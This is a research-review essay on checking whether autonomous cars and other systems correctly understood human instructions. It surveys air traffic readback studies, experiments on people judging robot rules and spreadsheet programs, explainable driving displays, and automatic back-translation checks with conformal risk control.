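Traum adds a test for how strongly a listener's next turn shows that they took in the previous utterance. The evidence is strong if the turn would make no sense otherwise, as with a short answer to a question, and weak if the listener could have said the same thing anyway. By this test, a car that continues down the street after a passenger says "pull over when you can" has given almost no evidence of whether it took in the instruction.

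People have better techniques than repetition for the problem of the two white vans. In one exchange quoted by Clark and Brennan, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the listener asks whether this is Joe Wright. The first speaker never supplied that name, so the listener must have picked out a particular person to produce it. In another, a researcher asks someone about the colour of a flower in a photograph, and the person points and says, "You mean this one?" A car could similarly ask "The van with the ladder on its roof?" or outline a van on a screen. It could not produce either reply just by repeating the passenger's words. If the software built the description from the object it had selected, the passenger could notice many grounding errors, and r, the share of errors that show in the paraphrase, would rise.

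How well people can confirm instructions depends on the setting. People talking face to face share their surroundings and can see what the other person is looking at, while people on the telephone can do neither. Passengers are on the same street as the car but cannot see what it is detecting, so when they refer to things outside, they are closer to the position of someone on the telephone.

### Readback and hearback on tape

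NASA's *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* found communication problems in over 70% of 28,000 safety reports that pilots and controllers submitted between 1976 and 1981. By 1988, controllers' failure to notice wrong readbacks was familiar enough that Monan subtitled *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* "The Hearback Problem". People file safety reports when something has gone wrong, so researchers turned to routine recordings to measure how often such errors happen.

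In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1993) used 47 non-consecutive hours of tape from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. About half came from periods that the centres considered busy and the rest from moderately busy ones. A former controller and three pilots listened to the tapes and recorded a readback error when a pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said, and a hearback error when the controller did not correct it.

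Three later studies used much the same method. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered ten airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered eight approach control facilities, which guide aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) again covered en route traffic, using ten hours of recordings from June 2016.

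| Study | Instructions | Readback errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, towers | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach control | 9,409 | 81 (0.86%) | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

Together, the four studies contain 136 readback errors in 22,598 instructions, or about one in 166. Controllers missed 44 of them, which leaves an uncorrected error in about one instruction in 514. They therefore caught roughly two thirds of the errors that could be heard in the readback. This corresponds to a value of about 0.68 for n, the chance in the paraphrase check that the listener notices an error that shows.

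Controllers working near airports missed 39 of 100 errors, while en route controllers missed 5 of 36, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Controllers near airports were also busier. The approach tapes contain about 196 instructions an hour, or one every 18 seconds, compared with 76 an hour on the 1993 en route tapes. Workload is a plausible explanation for the difference, but none of the studies tested it.

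Some of the missed errors were large. One en route controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller gave the local air pressure setting without correcting the error. When an approach controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210 knots, the pilot swapped the two numbers and the controller did not react. Approach controllers missed 16 of 29 errors in headings but only 3 of 14 in altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest this may be because controllers assign the same altitudes repeatedly. "We are all set up to hear what we expect to hear," Cardosi writes. If trained controllers can miss a wrong number while checking for one, a passenger can probably miss an error in a fluent sentence.

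### Longer messages

Pilots make more mistakes reading back long instructions. On the 1993 en route tapes, instructions with five or more pieces of information were about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the readback errors. In approach control, the error rate rose from 0.7% for one piece of information to 3.6% for five, then fell to 0.7% for six, though the last figure is based on only two errors. Cardosi and colleagues point out that some long messages near airports are predictable, so pilots who know the local procedures have less to remember.

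Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, analysed 51 hours of busy en route traffic from 2006. They found errors in 151 of 3,799 readbacks (4.0%), several times the rate in the other en route studies. Heavier traffic, more international flights and a more detailed scoring scheme could each have contributed, but the figures do not show by how much. Errors were again more common when controllers put more topics, such as altitude, speed and route, into one message. Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics per message.

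A more detailed paraphrase can expose more errors, which raises r, but it also gives the passenger more to compare with what they wanted, which may lower n. The aviation studies measured how accurately pilots repeat long messages, not how well controllers check them, so they are only weak evidence of how far n would fall. One remedy is to split the message. Clark and Brennan describe speakers who give an address in short instalments and wait for the listener to repeat each one. A car could confirm the van first and the side of the junction second, if it had time for two questions.

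### What the tapes leave out

Tape analysts can only count errors that are audible on the recording. In one case, a pilot read back a radio frequency correctly and then dialled a different one. Cardosi and colleagues know about it only because the pilot called back to ask for the frequency again. These studies give no rate for errors made after a correct readback, which are the kind a passenger would worry about. The analysts listened to one controller's position for an hour and did not follow flights onward, so they would not have heard most such errors.

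In the 1993 study, pilots also read back only 71% of instructions in full. The rest received a partial readback, "roger" alone, some other reply or no reply. If a pilot misunderstood an instruction and said only "roger", the controller had no readback error to catch. The figure of 0.68 is therefore a value for n alone. Since r is unknown, 0.68 is only an upper limit on the share of all misunderstandings that readback caught in these studies.

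Cardosi also reports that some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back what they think they heard and count on the controller to correct them if they are wrong. This habit weakens the check, and given how many errors controllers miss, asking for a repeat is much safer. The same applies to a car that is unsure which van the passenger means. If it confidently paraphrases the instruction using its best guess, the passenger has to catch any error, whereas an open question ("Which white van?") shows the passenger that the car is unsure.

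### The right words from the wrong aircraft

A readback can repeat an instruction correctly and still come from the wrong aircraft. On the approach tapes, a controller told one flight to turn ten degrees left and descend to 11,000 feet, and the pilot of another flight from the same airline read the instruction back. Cardosi and colleagues also counted 79 cases in which the controller used one call sign (the name that identifies an aircraft on the radio) and the pilot answered with another. In about half of these cases, neither speaker corrected the difference.

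Most call sign mismatches are probably harmless. Cardosi found 29 on the 1993 en route tapes, 18 of them uncorrected, but none caused a serious problem, and there was no sign that the second call sign belonged to another aircraft on the frequency. Controllers can also recognise a pilot's voice. In both settings, though, mismatched call signs went uncorrected more often than wrong readbacks did. A passenger faces a similar problem when the wording is correct but the van is the wrong one, and has no familiar voice to help identify it.

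### Checking only when in doubt

In conversation, people often check only the parts they doubt. Clark and Brennan quote a speaker who, unsure of a name, says "a man called Annegra?" in a questioning tone. The listener knows who is meant and corrects the name to Allegra. A speaker who was sure of the name would have had no reason to ask.

Ambiguity often goes unnoticed because a speaker with one meaning in mind may not see the other. In "the man killed the woman with the gun", "with the gun" could describe either the killer's weapon or the victim. If the listener repeated the sentence word for word, the speaker would hear the intended meaning again. Asking "You mean that the woman had the gun?" would distinguish the two readings. A car can do the same by replying in words that fit only one reading, such as "the exit after this one" when told to take "the next exit".

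Tone of voice can mislead a speaker in a similar way. People who can hear each other use intonation, as Clark and Brennan point out, but written messages lose it. A passenger who stresses "that" in "that van" may assume the car registered the stress, but a car that converts speech to text will have dropped it.

The speaker and the listener can also want different amounts of checking. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching his five-year-old son a game and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied with it. A car that asks for confirmation only when its own confidence is low applies the son's standard, even though only the passenger, like the father, knows what the instruction meant.

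### What a passenger has of all this

Like a controller checking a reply, a passenger who hears a paraphrase of their instruction knows what they wanted. The passenger has only one vehicle to think about and may give only a few instructions per trip, so they can give each reply more attention than a busy approach controller can. A driver who gives instructions while watching traffic has less attention to spare.

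Passengers and autonomous cars lack the small fixed vocabulary that pilots and controllers share. Most items in an air traffic instruction are numbers or terms with an agreed meaning, yet about one in five tower readback errors confused the left and right runways of the same number. Requiring passengers to use a fixed vocabulary would bring back the limits of the three-label taxi. As a compromise, passengers could say what they like while the car replies only in a few fixed forms with agreed meanings. Passengers would then have to learn far less than pilots do.

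Passengers are not trained to confirm instructions, and such training has no clear counterpart for the car. Pilots learn what a heading is, practise repeating one, and know that an error could kill them. Controllers learn which errors pilots make. A passenger could learn which errors a car makes only if those errors persisted through software updates.

The third support is the controller's view of the aircraft. Controllers can see its altitude and position, as Cardosi notes, so they can still catch a pilot who reads back 12,000 feet and descends through it. This second check does not depend on what the pilot says. It also works on a slower timescale than driving. In the Kansas City recordings, an average of eight seconds passed between the start of a controller's instruction to change frequency and the start of the pilot's reply. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 110 metres in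 that time.

A passenger watching through the window can see a wrong manoeuvre only after it has begun. The closest substitute for confirming the instruction is to show the planned path on a screen beforehand, which helps only if the car then follows that path.

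## Experiments in which people check what a machine says it will do

An air traffic controller checks a readback by comparing it with what they just said. Checking a machine's account of what it will do is harder, because one sentence may permit many outcomes and none of them has happened yet. Experimenters have measured this skill most precisely with simulated robots and spreadsheets, where they can count how often people reach the right answer. Experiments with passengers are closer to a robotaxi ride, but they have mostly measured how people feel about the ride.

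### Approving rules that allow failure

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could tell from a written rule if a robot would always do its job. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which can express measured quantities and time limits. The simulated robot played capture the flag on a grid, where it had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 game positions, each with a rule that restricted the robot's movements. They had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rule would win, whether some permitted route would lose, or whether no route could obey the rule.

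Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as decision trees and some as English text. The English version translated every symbol, gave each condition its own line and indented the conditions that depended on others.

On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They tended to prefer the English text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. This counts against paraphrase checks, because participants did poorly even though the English text expressed everything in the formula. In terms of the catch rate, r was close to 1 and the failures came from n, the reader's side.

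The game was harder than most of what a passenger would have to judge. Participants had to consider every route that a rule allowed, whereas a passenger who hears "behind the white van" only has to check whether that is the place they meant. The game is more like judging a lasting setting such as "keep more distance to the car in front", which also applies in situations the passenger has not thought of.

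Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), but some of these participants still did badly. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence in a "yes" was a poor guide to whether it was correct. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

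Participants' errors tended towards approval. More than half of their answers were wrong when a rule allowed the robot to lose, compared with fewer than half when the rule was sound. Some of the wrong answers about losing rules may have been rejections for the wrong reason, so the error rate doesn't show exactly how many of these rules participants failed to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning route and stop once they find it. A passenger who hears "I'll pull over by the white van" may likewise picture a neat stop at the kerb and agree.

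Researchers had largely assumed that rules written in temporal logic are readable. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe the logic as interpretable, transparent or explainable. None of the papers had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

### Misread operators

Some of the difficulty comes from the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write linear temporal logic, a version of temporal logic without numerical time limits. They began the project after two of them attended a robotics talk where the speaker introduced the logic incorrectly and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they gave written surveys to 90 students, then 57 students, then 29 researchers who had used the logic before. Eleven more students worked through the questions aloud.

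Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Students and researchers made similar errors. Translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors. In a car, the software does this translation, so the passenger avoids the hardest task but still has to read the formula to check it.

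One survey question shows how a misreading can happen. A panel has a red, a green and a blue light. Only green and blue are on in the first state, and all three are on in every later state. Does this sequence satisfy the following formula?

Red

The sequence does not satisfy the formula "Red", because a formula with no temporal operator concerns only the first state, and the red light is off in that state. Someone who reads the formula as "eventually Red" will say that the sequence satisfies it, because the light comes on later. According to Siu and colleagues, who reanalysed some of the survey data, people commonly added "eventually" or "always" where the formula had neither, or ignored them where they appeared. For a car, the formula "in the right lane" would concern only the present moment, so the car could leave the lane a second later without violating it.

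People also misread "until", which has a stricter meaning in the logic than in conversation. The formula x U y requires that y happen at some point and that x hold up to then. A passenger who says "stay in this lane until the van moves" is not promising that the van will move, but the formula requires it to. The passenger probably also expects the car to change lanes afterwards, which the formula does not require. Translating U back into English as "until" would be correct symbol by symbol but would still mislead the passenger.

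### Practice at finding the bad case

Since plain English did not measurably raise accuracy in the flag game, researchers at the same laboratory tried to improve the search for bad outcomes instead. For *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 adults for a simpler version of the game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, and each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

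A control group judged whether a rule was valid without having to draw routes. Two other groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked every route and rejected any that broke the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
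| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Only 13 to 15 people remained in each group after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of ten points or more. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but guessing alone would give 50% here because there were only two answers. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, people knew about 30% of the answers in this study and 18% in the earlier one.

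The routes help to explain the mistakes. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the rule. Participants whose routes obeyed the rule were more likely to judge it correctly if it was sound, but more likely to judge it wrongly if it allowed the robot to lose. Those who made this mistake despite obeying the rule had found three winning routes and concluded from these overly favourable examples that the rule was safe.

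One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught even then, they only had to check whether it could reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the user. A car could apply the second idea by describing the least welcome stop that its interpretation allows, so that the passenger does not have to imagine it. It could ask, "I may have to stop in the traffic lane next to the van. Is that all right?"

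### Restating the program instead of the request

In the flag game, people read a rule that governed the robot. Most language interfaces can't guarantee this, because a restatement can just echo the user's words. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that avoids this problem. Users typed requests about a spreadsheet, and the language model Codex turned each request into a short program, which ran without the user seeing it. Separate software then analysed the program and described it in English as a series of steps, which users could edit and submit as a new request. Liu and colleagues call this *grounded abstraction matching*. "Abstraction matching" means finding the level of detail at which a request will work, and "grounded" means that the description shown to the user comes from the program the system wrote.

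One task was to count how many times the city of New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football championship. The spreadsheet had one column for the winning team and another for the city that hosted the game. When participants asked their question, the program counted the games played *in* New Orleans. An echo of the request, such as "You want the number of Super Bowls New Orleans has won", would not have revealed the mistake. The generated description began with selecting the rows where "Host City" was New Orleans, and one participant recalled seeing immediately that the system had picked the wrong column, an error comparable to a vehicle picking the wrong van.

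A description that matched the program exactly could still mislead the user. The programming language counts from zero, so a request for "the item in position 1" fetches the second item. Liu and colleagues therefore made their software add one to such numbers before showing them to users and subtract one before returning them to the model. A driver and a car could misunderstand each other in the same way if they counted motorway exits differently.

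They also tested whether the descriptions worked as instructions by feeding them back to the model. The new program gave the same output as the original about 85% of the time, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from participants. The other 15% may include correct descriptions that the model misread. For the same reason, a passenger who repeated a car's own wording back to it could get a different result.

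Liu and colleagues compared two groups of 12 people to find out whether the descriptions helped. One group used the grounded interface. The other used an interface that encouraged them to split a request into steps and specify the kind of answer they expected. Everyone finished all three tasks.

| Measure | Grounded descriptions | General guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average total time | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
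| Average requests needed, task 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Average requests needed, task 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average requests needed, task 3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Times users built on a partial answer | 19 | 7 |
| Times users started afresh, tasks 2 and 3 | 3 | 10 |

Differences in time, number of requests, reported workload and ease of use were not statistically significant. But the grounded descriptions helped users after an error. Users who saw them could more often tell that an answer was partly right, so they added the missing step instead of starting again. Several also reported more trust in the results.

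These users could see the output as well as the description, and they had up to 15 minutes for each task. Empty cells or an implausible total could alert them to a problem, and they then read the description to find the cause. The experiment therefore does not measure how often users would catch errors from the description alone.

The method also needs a program that software can analyse, and an end-to-end model has no such program. Even for short spreadsheet programs, the software failed to produce a description for 13 of 159 requests. The method should suit cars that turn an instruction into a label or a formal command, where fixed templates could name the chosen action and object.

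### Judging examples instead of sentences

Asking the user for a plain "yes" may fail even when the restatement is faithful. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) argues that laziness, excessive trust in automation and the wish to get on with the job lead people to confirm without checking, as has happened with security and medical alerts. In its alternative, called *pick*, a language model writes several candidate formulas for a request. Software then finds scenarios that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each scenario. The answers eliminate candidates without the user having to read a formula.

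Suppose a car could interpret "pull over by the white van" in three ways: stop at the kerb behind it, stop at the kerb in front of it, or stop alongside it in the traffic lane. The car could show the passenger a picture of itself double-parked and ask whether that would be acceptable. If the passenger says no, the car can rule out the third interpretation and use a second picture to distinguish between the other two. Answering without thinking is harder here than with a paraphrase, because the right answer is sometimes no.

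Other groups have developed the same idea. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues apply it to ordinary programming, where users judge concrete test cases instead of a prose description. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use a language model to translate written requirements for safety-critical systems into formal specifications, then check the translations with simple examples that distinguish competing versions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes an algorithm that infers a formula from labelled examples and answers to plain-language questions. It identified every formula in its benchmark with few questions, but its developers have not yet tested it with people, who would sometimes mislabel examples.

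People may judge single examples better than general rules. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the surveys by Greenman and colleagues and found that the survey participants matched individual sequences to formulas more accurately than participants in Siu's own study had judged whole rules. The comparison is rough because the survey participants had training and chose between two answers instead of three. The survey participants still showed some tendency to approve, as they were worse at recognising a mismatch than a match in at least one round.

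The drawback is that people must answer many questions. In trials of *pick*, people with almost no knowledge of temporal logic typically classified 8 to 13 examples to sort through three to nine candidates. A passenger approaching a van has time to classify perhaps one. The method is much better suited to lasting preferences, such as following distance or how readily the car should overtake, which a passenger could settle before the trip.

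Examples also have a mathematical limit. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) proves that no finite set of ordinary examples can separate certain formulas from all their rivals. "Eventually" shows why. Compare these two rules, where p means "the car has pulled over":

F p: the car pulls over at some point
Fₙ p: the car pulls over within n steps

For any finite list of example drives labelled according to the first rule, there is a value of n for which the second rule gives every drive the same label. The car pulls over at some step in every accepted drive and never pulls over in a rejected one, so n can be the latest step at which it pulls over in any drive on the list. A longer list can only require a larger n.

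This is Kripke's point about "plus" and "quus" stated as a theorem, and it limits a practical checker less than it might seem to. If the system has only a fixed set of candidates, a finite number of examples can separate any that differ. The algorithm in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* relies on a similar restriction, a maximum size for the formula it searches for. Examples can therefore help the user find the candidate that fits best. They don't help if every candidate is wrong, for example if the candidates are three places to stop near the wrong van.

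### What passengers feel and what they notice

Research on passengers has concentrated on explanations of what the car is doing. In the on-road study *What and When to Explain?*, mixed-reality displays showed people what the vehicle had perceived. The displays improved perceived safety, trust and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even when they gave no reasons for the car's behaviour. A display like this could help a passenger catch a grounding error in a way a sentence cannot, by showing whether the car had detected the white van at all.

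Perceived safety, however, is a poor measure of whether passengers can catch mistakes. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, vague and specific spoken explanations produced similar gains in perceived safety. A designer who chooses wording by how safe passengers feel therefore has no reason to avoid vague explanations, even though they hide more errors. Feeling and performance also diverge outside driving. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

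*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) measured whether people could predict what the car would do, which is closer to a check. The study came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving company Motional. Its method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), makes a learned planner base its decisions on concepts that people can understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and displays the active concepts in real time. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the display helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results.

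In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a senior author of the study who works at Motional, describes two incidents from the tests. In the first, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver inferred from the car's behaviour alone that the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

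In the second incident, the car stopped properly for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that a separate backup system had applied the brakes. The display revealed a weakness that correct driving had hidden and that neither a paraphrase check nor a record of good rides could have revealed.

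The cyclist incident also qualifies Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, one of the displayed concepts triggered it. In that incident, the backup system braked for a separate reason, so the displayed concepts may accurately explain the planner's decisions but not everything the car does.

CW-Net is good evidence that information from inside a driving system can correct a person's expectations, but it was not tested with instructions. No one told the car to pull over and then used the display to check whether it had chosen the right place. The safety driver at the traffic cone also saw the fault several times and had researchers on hand to move the cone, while a passenger would usually have one brief chance to catch a mistake. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to show that the insight comes early enough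 for people to intervene reliably.

Few studies plant a misunderstood instruction and count how many passengers notice it, so the desk experiments have to substitute for them. Those experiments could underestimate how many passengers would notice, because their tasks were harder than comparing one sentence with one intention. They could also overestimate it, because participants in the flag game earned money for correct answers, worked without traffic around them and knew they were there to look for faults. Half of the rules they saw in the first study were bad, whereas a passenger whose car has correctly interpreted the last fifty instructions has much less reason to suspect the next one and will probably listen less carefully to its paraphrase.

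## Automatic checks: translating back, asking and declining

A passenger's attention fades after fifty correct paraphrases, but software can compare every paraphrase with the instruction equally thoroughly. Several research groups have therefore automated the checking. Some systems translate an interpretation back into English and score how well it matches the instruction. Others look for signs of ambiguity and ask the user a question. Because no passenger has to take part in the tests, researchers can test these systems on hundreds or thousands of instructions with known answers.

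### From an instruction to a formula and back

The method of Wang and colleagues, SCP-NL2TL, can be added to any software that translates sentences into temporal logic. It begins with four steps:

1. The translator turns the instruction into a formula.
2. A language model, GPT-5.2, turns the formula back into English. It receives the formula but not the instruction, so it cannot echo the user's words.
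3. A second model, GPT-5.4, acts as a judge. It compares the new sentence with the instruction and gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning.
4. The software averages the marks, converts the average to a fraction and subtracts it from 1. A high score means a suspicious translation, and an ungrammatical formula gets the maximum of 1.

In one example, the instruction says in clumsy English that if p holds then q must hold, and that this "has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The first formula below is the translator's, and the second is the reference, which the benchmark counts as correct. The arrow means "if … then".

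G[3,12] (p → q)
G (p → G[3,12] q)

If p is "an ambulance passes" and q is "the car stays in its lane", the translator's rule stops applying 12 time units from now. The reference rule applies to every ambulance on the trip and restarts the count each time one passes. The judge's marks of 95, 70, 40 and 68 gave a score of 0.318, and the method withheld the formula. A correct translation in the same set scored 0.045. Some human readers would probably agree with the translator, since the English leaves it unclear which rule the writer meant.

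The method also measures how stable the translation is. It runs the translator five times and finds the largest group of formulas with the same meaning. If four of the five agree, the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The final score is the average of this score and the back-translation score.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a score that always ranks the wrong translation as more suspicious would achieve 1.

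They tested three logics: signal temporal logic (STL), linear temporal logic (LTL) and SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlaps".

| | STL | SpaTiaL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | GPT-5.2 | Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
| Wrong translations before any check | about 48% | about 15% | 50% to 65% |
| AUROC, back-translation | 0.634 | 0.871 | 0.693 |
| AUROC, agreement between repeats | 0.655 | 0.867 | 0.606 |
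| AUROC, both combined | 0.706 | 0.920 | 0.712 |
| Accepted at a 10% risk budget | 34.7% | 88.9% | none |

Back-translation alone ranks a pair of STL translations correctly less than two-thirds of the time. It does much better on SpaTiaL, but a different model did the translating there, so the logic may not be the reason. The LLaMA model had extra training on the task, while GPT-5.2 had only twenty worked examples in its prompt.

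Neither translator is among the newest models, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. A small model trained on the same benchmark as the STL and LTL tests had an error rate of about 2%, so much of GPT-5.2's 48% error rate may come from unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions. The small model made too few errors for Wang and colleagues to measure how well the scores would catch them.

Translating the formula back into English did not always help. A judge that compared the instruction directly with the formula did about as well as back-translation or slightly better on STL (0.630) and SpaTiaL (0.892). Back-translation had a clearer advantage on LTL, where it scored 0.693 against 0.651.

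Agreement between repeated translations does not guarantee that they are correct, because a model can misread a sentence the same way every time. When the five STL translations agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. Disagreement is a useful warning, since 77.8% were wrong when the translations disagreed. Back-translation catches some of the repeated errors, but its AUROC on them was only 0.600.

There are some errors that no such score can detect. The benchmark contains 114 instruction strings that appear with conflicting reference formulas. Suppose a sentence appears once with reference A and once with reference B, and the translator writes A both times. One of these answers is wrong, but the check receives the same sentence and formula each time, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. A better judge would not help, because the missing information is not in the text. The same problem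 arises when two drivers say "take the next exit" and mean different exits. To tell them apart, a car needs something besides the words, such as the driver's usual route or an answer to a question.

The tests also leave out grounding. Instructions in the STL and LTL sets use placeholders such as "prop_1", and SpaTiaL uses names such as "obj_r". A translator cannot choose the wrong white van when the instruction already contains the right van's label. The AUROC figures therefore apply to errors in operators, time intervals and scope, which are only part of what can go wrong with "pull over by the white van".

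### Measuring the echo

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test paraphrases of program specifications and mathematical theorems. Its benchmark pairs 3,234 plain-English requirements with formal statements, some faithful and some with a deliberate error. A third of the statements look different from the original but mean the same, so a judge cannot score well just by noticing that the text was edited.

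In one case, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list. The formal statement has the right structure but removes the last element instead. One model, without seeing the requirement, describes the statement in English as keeping everything except the last element. A second model compares this description with the requirement and finds the difference. A car that confused the front of a parking bay with the back would make a similar mistake.

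Amster and colleagues report the average of two rates: the share of faithful statements that the judge accepts and the share of faulty ones that it rejects. These correspond to a and c in the paraphrase check. The average was between 79.6% and 84.0% across four formal languages when the judge saw the requirement and the formal statement together, and between 87.9% and 93.1% with the blind description.

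They then let the describing model see the requirement. The share of errors caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while acceptance of faithful statements held steady or rose. This drop measures the echo effect, and it is modest because the model still had the formal statement. An in-car paraphraser that works only from the user's words would do far worse.

Blind description helped mostly by reducing false alarms. It caught fewer errors in three of the four languages than a direct judge that had a list of harmless rewrites. The largest drop was in Lean, from 95.9% to 88.4%. The advantage also shrank with a stronger judge. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had the list and could see the formal statement, adding the description made little difference. Newer models may therefore be able to check formulas directly, but a passenger would still need the English version.

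Another approach adds a third translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates the back-translated sentence into a second formula and uses logic software to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This replaces a judge's opinion with an exact comparison, but it can miss an error in the first translation. If "pull over by the white van" becomes a formula for "stop", the back-translation is "stop the car", which translates to "stop" again. The formulas match, although both omit the kerb and the van. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient and discusses an additional check on the meaning of the text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip does not always mean that the first translation was correct.

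Carefully written requirements can do very well on this test. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine passed. Engineers write such requirements to be precise, but passengers speak spontaneously.

### Declining within a risk budget

Turning a suspicion score into a decision requires a cut-off. Wang and colleagues set it with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. The method limits the *joint risk*, the probability that a translation is both wrong and accepted. This probability is calculated over all instructions, including those the system declines. In the notation of the paraphrase check, the joint risk is e(1 − c).

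The calibration set contains n instructions with known correct formulas. The software translates and scores each one. For a cut-off τ, N(τ) is the number of wrong translations with scores at or below τ. The method chooses the highest cut-off that satisfies

(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen instruction as if it were another accepted error.

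Suppose four of 19 calibration translations are wrong, with scores of 0.08, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.42. With a budget of 10%, N(τ) + 1 can be at most 2, so the cut-off can let through only one wrong translation. The cut-off is therefore the highest calibration score below 0.21, say 0.19. If ten correct translations score 0.19 or less, the system accepts 11 of the 19, including the wrong one that scored 0.08. It then accepts a new instruction that scores 0.15 and declines one that scores 0.25.

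With a budget of 5%, no wrong translation may pass, so the cut-off has to drop below 0.08. With so few examples, the system can't meet a budget of 4%, since even zero errors would give 1/20, or 5%, so it would decline everything.

Many wrong translations with the same low score can have the same effect. The agreement score takes only five values, so a cut-off has to accept or reject large groups of translations together. On STL, this cut-off could not guarantee any budget below about 27%.

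At a 10% budget, the combined score accepted 34.7% of STL instructions and 88.9% of SpaTiaL instructions. The 10% joint-risk guarantee allows up to 100 accepted errors per 1,000 instructions, on average. On STL, only 347 of those 1,000 would be accepted, so as many as 29% of the accepted translations could be wrong. On SpaTiaL, the figure is about 11%. These higher rates are the relevant ones for a user who has just heard that the system accepted an instruction.

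The combined score's acceptance rate on STL, 34.7%, is closer to that of random selection than to that of a perfect score. If 48% of translations are wrong, a perfect score would allow 62% to be accepted within the budget, made up of the 52% that are correct and wrong ones amounting to 10% of the total. Random selection would allow about 21%.

Joint risk also assigns no penalty to declining. That may be reasonable for "drive a bit faster", but a passenger who feels ill and asks to stop could come to harm if the car declines because the request is worded unusually. A designer could set different budgets for different types of request, although each type would then need its own calibration examples.

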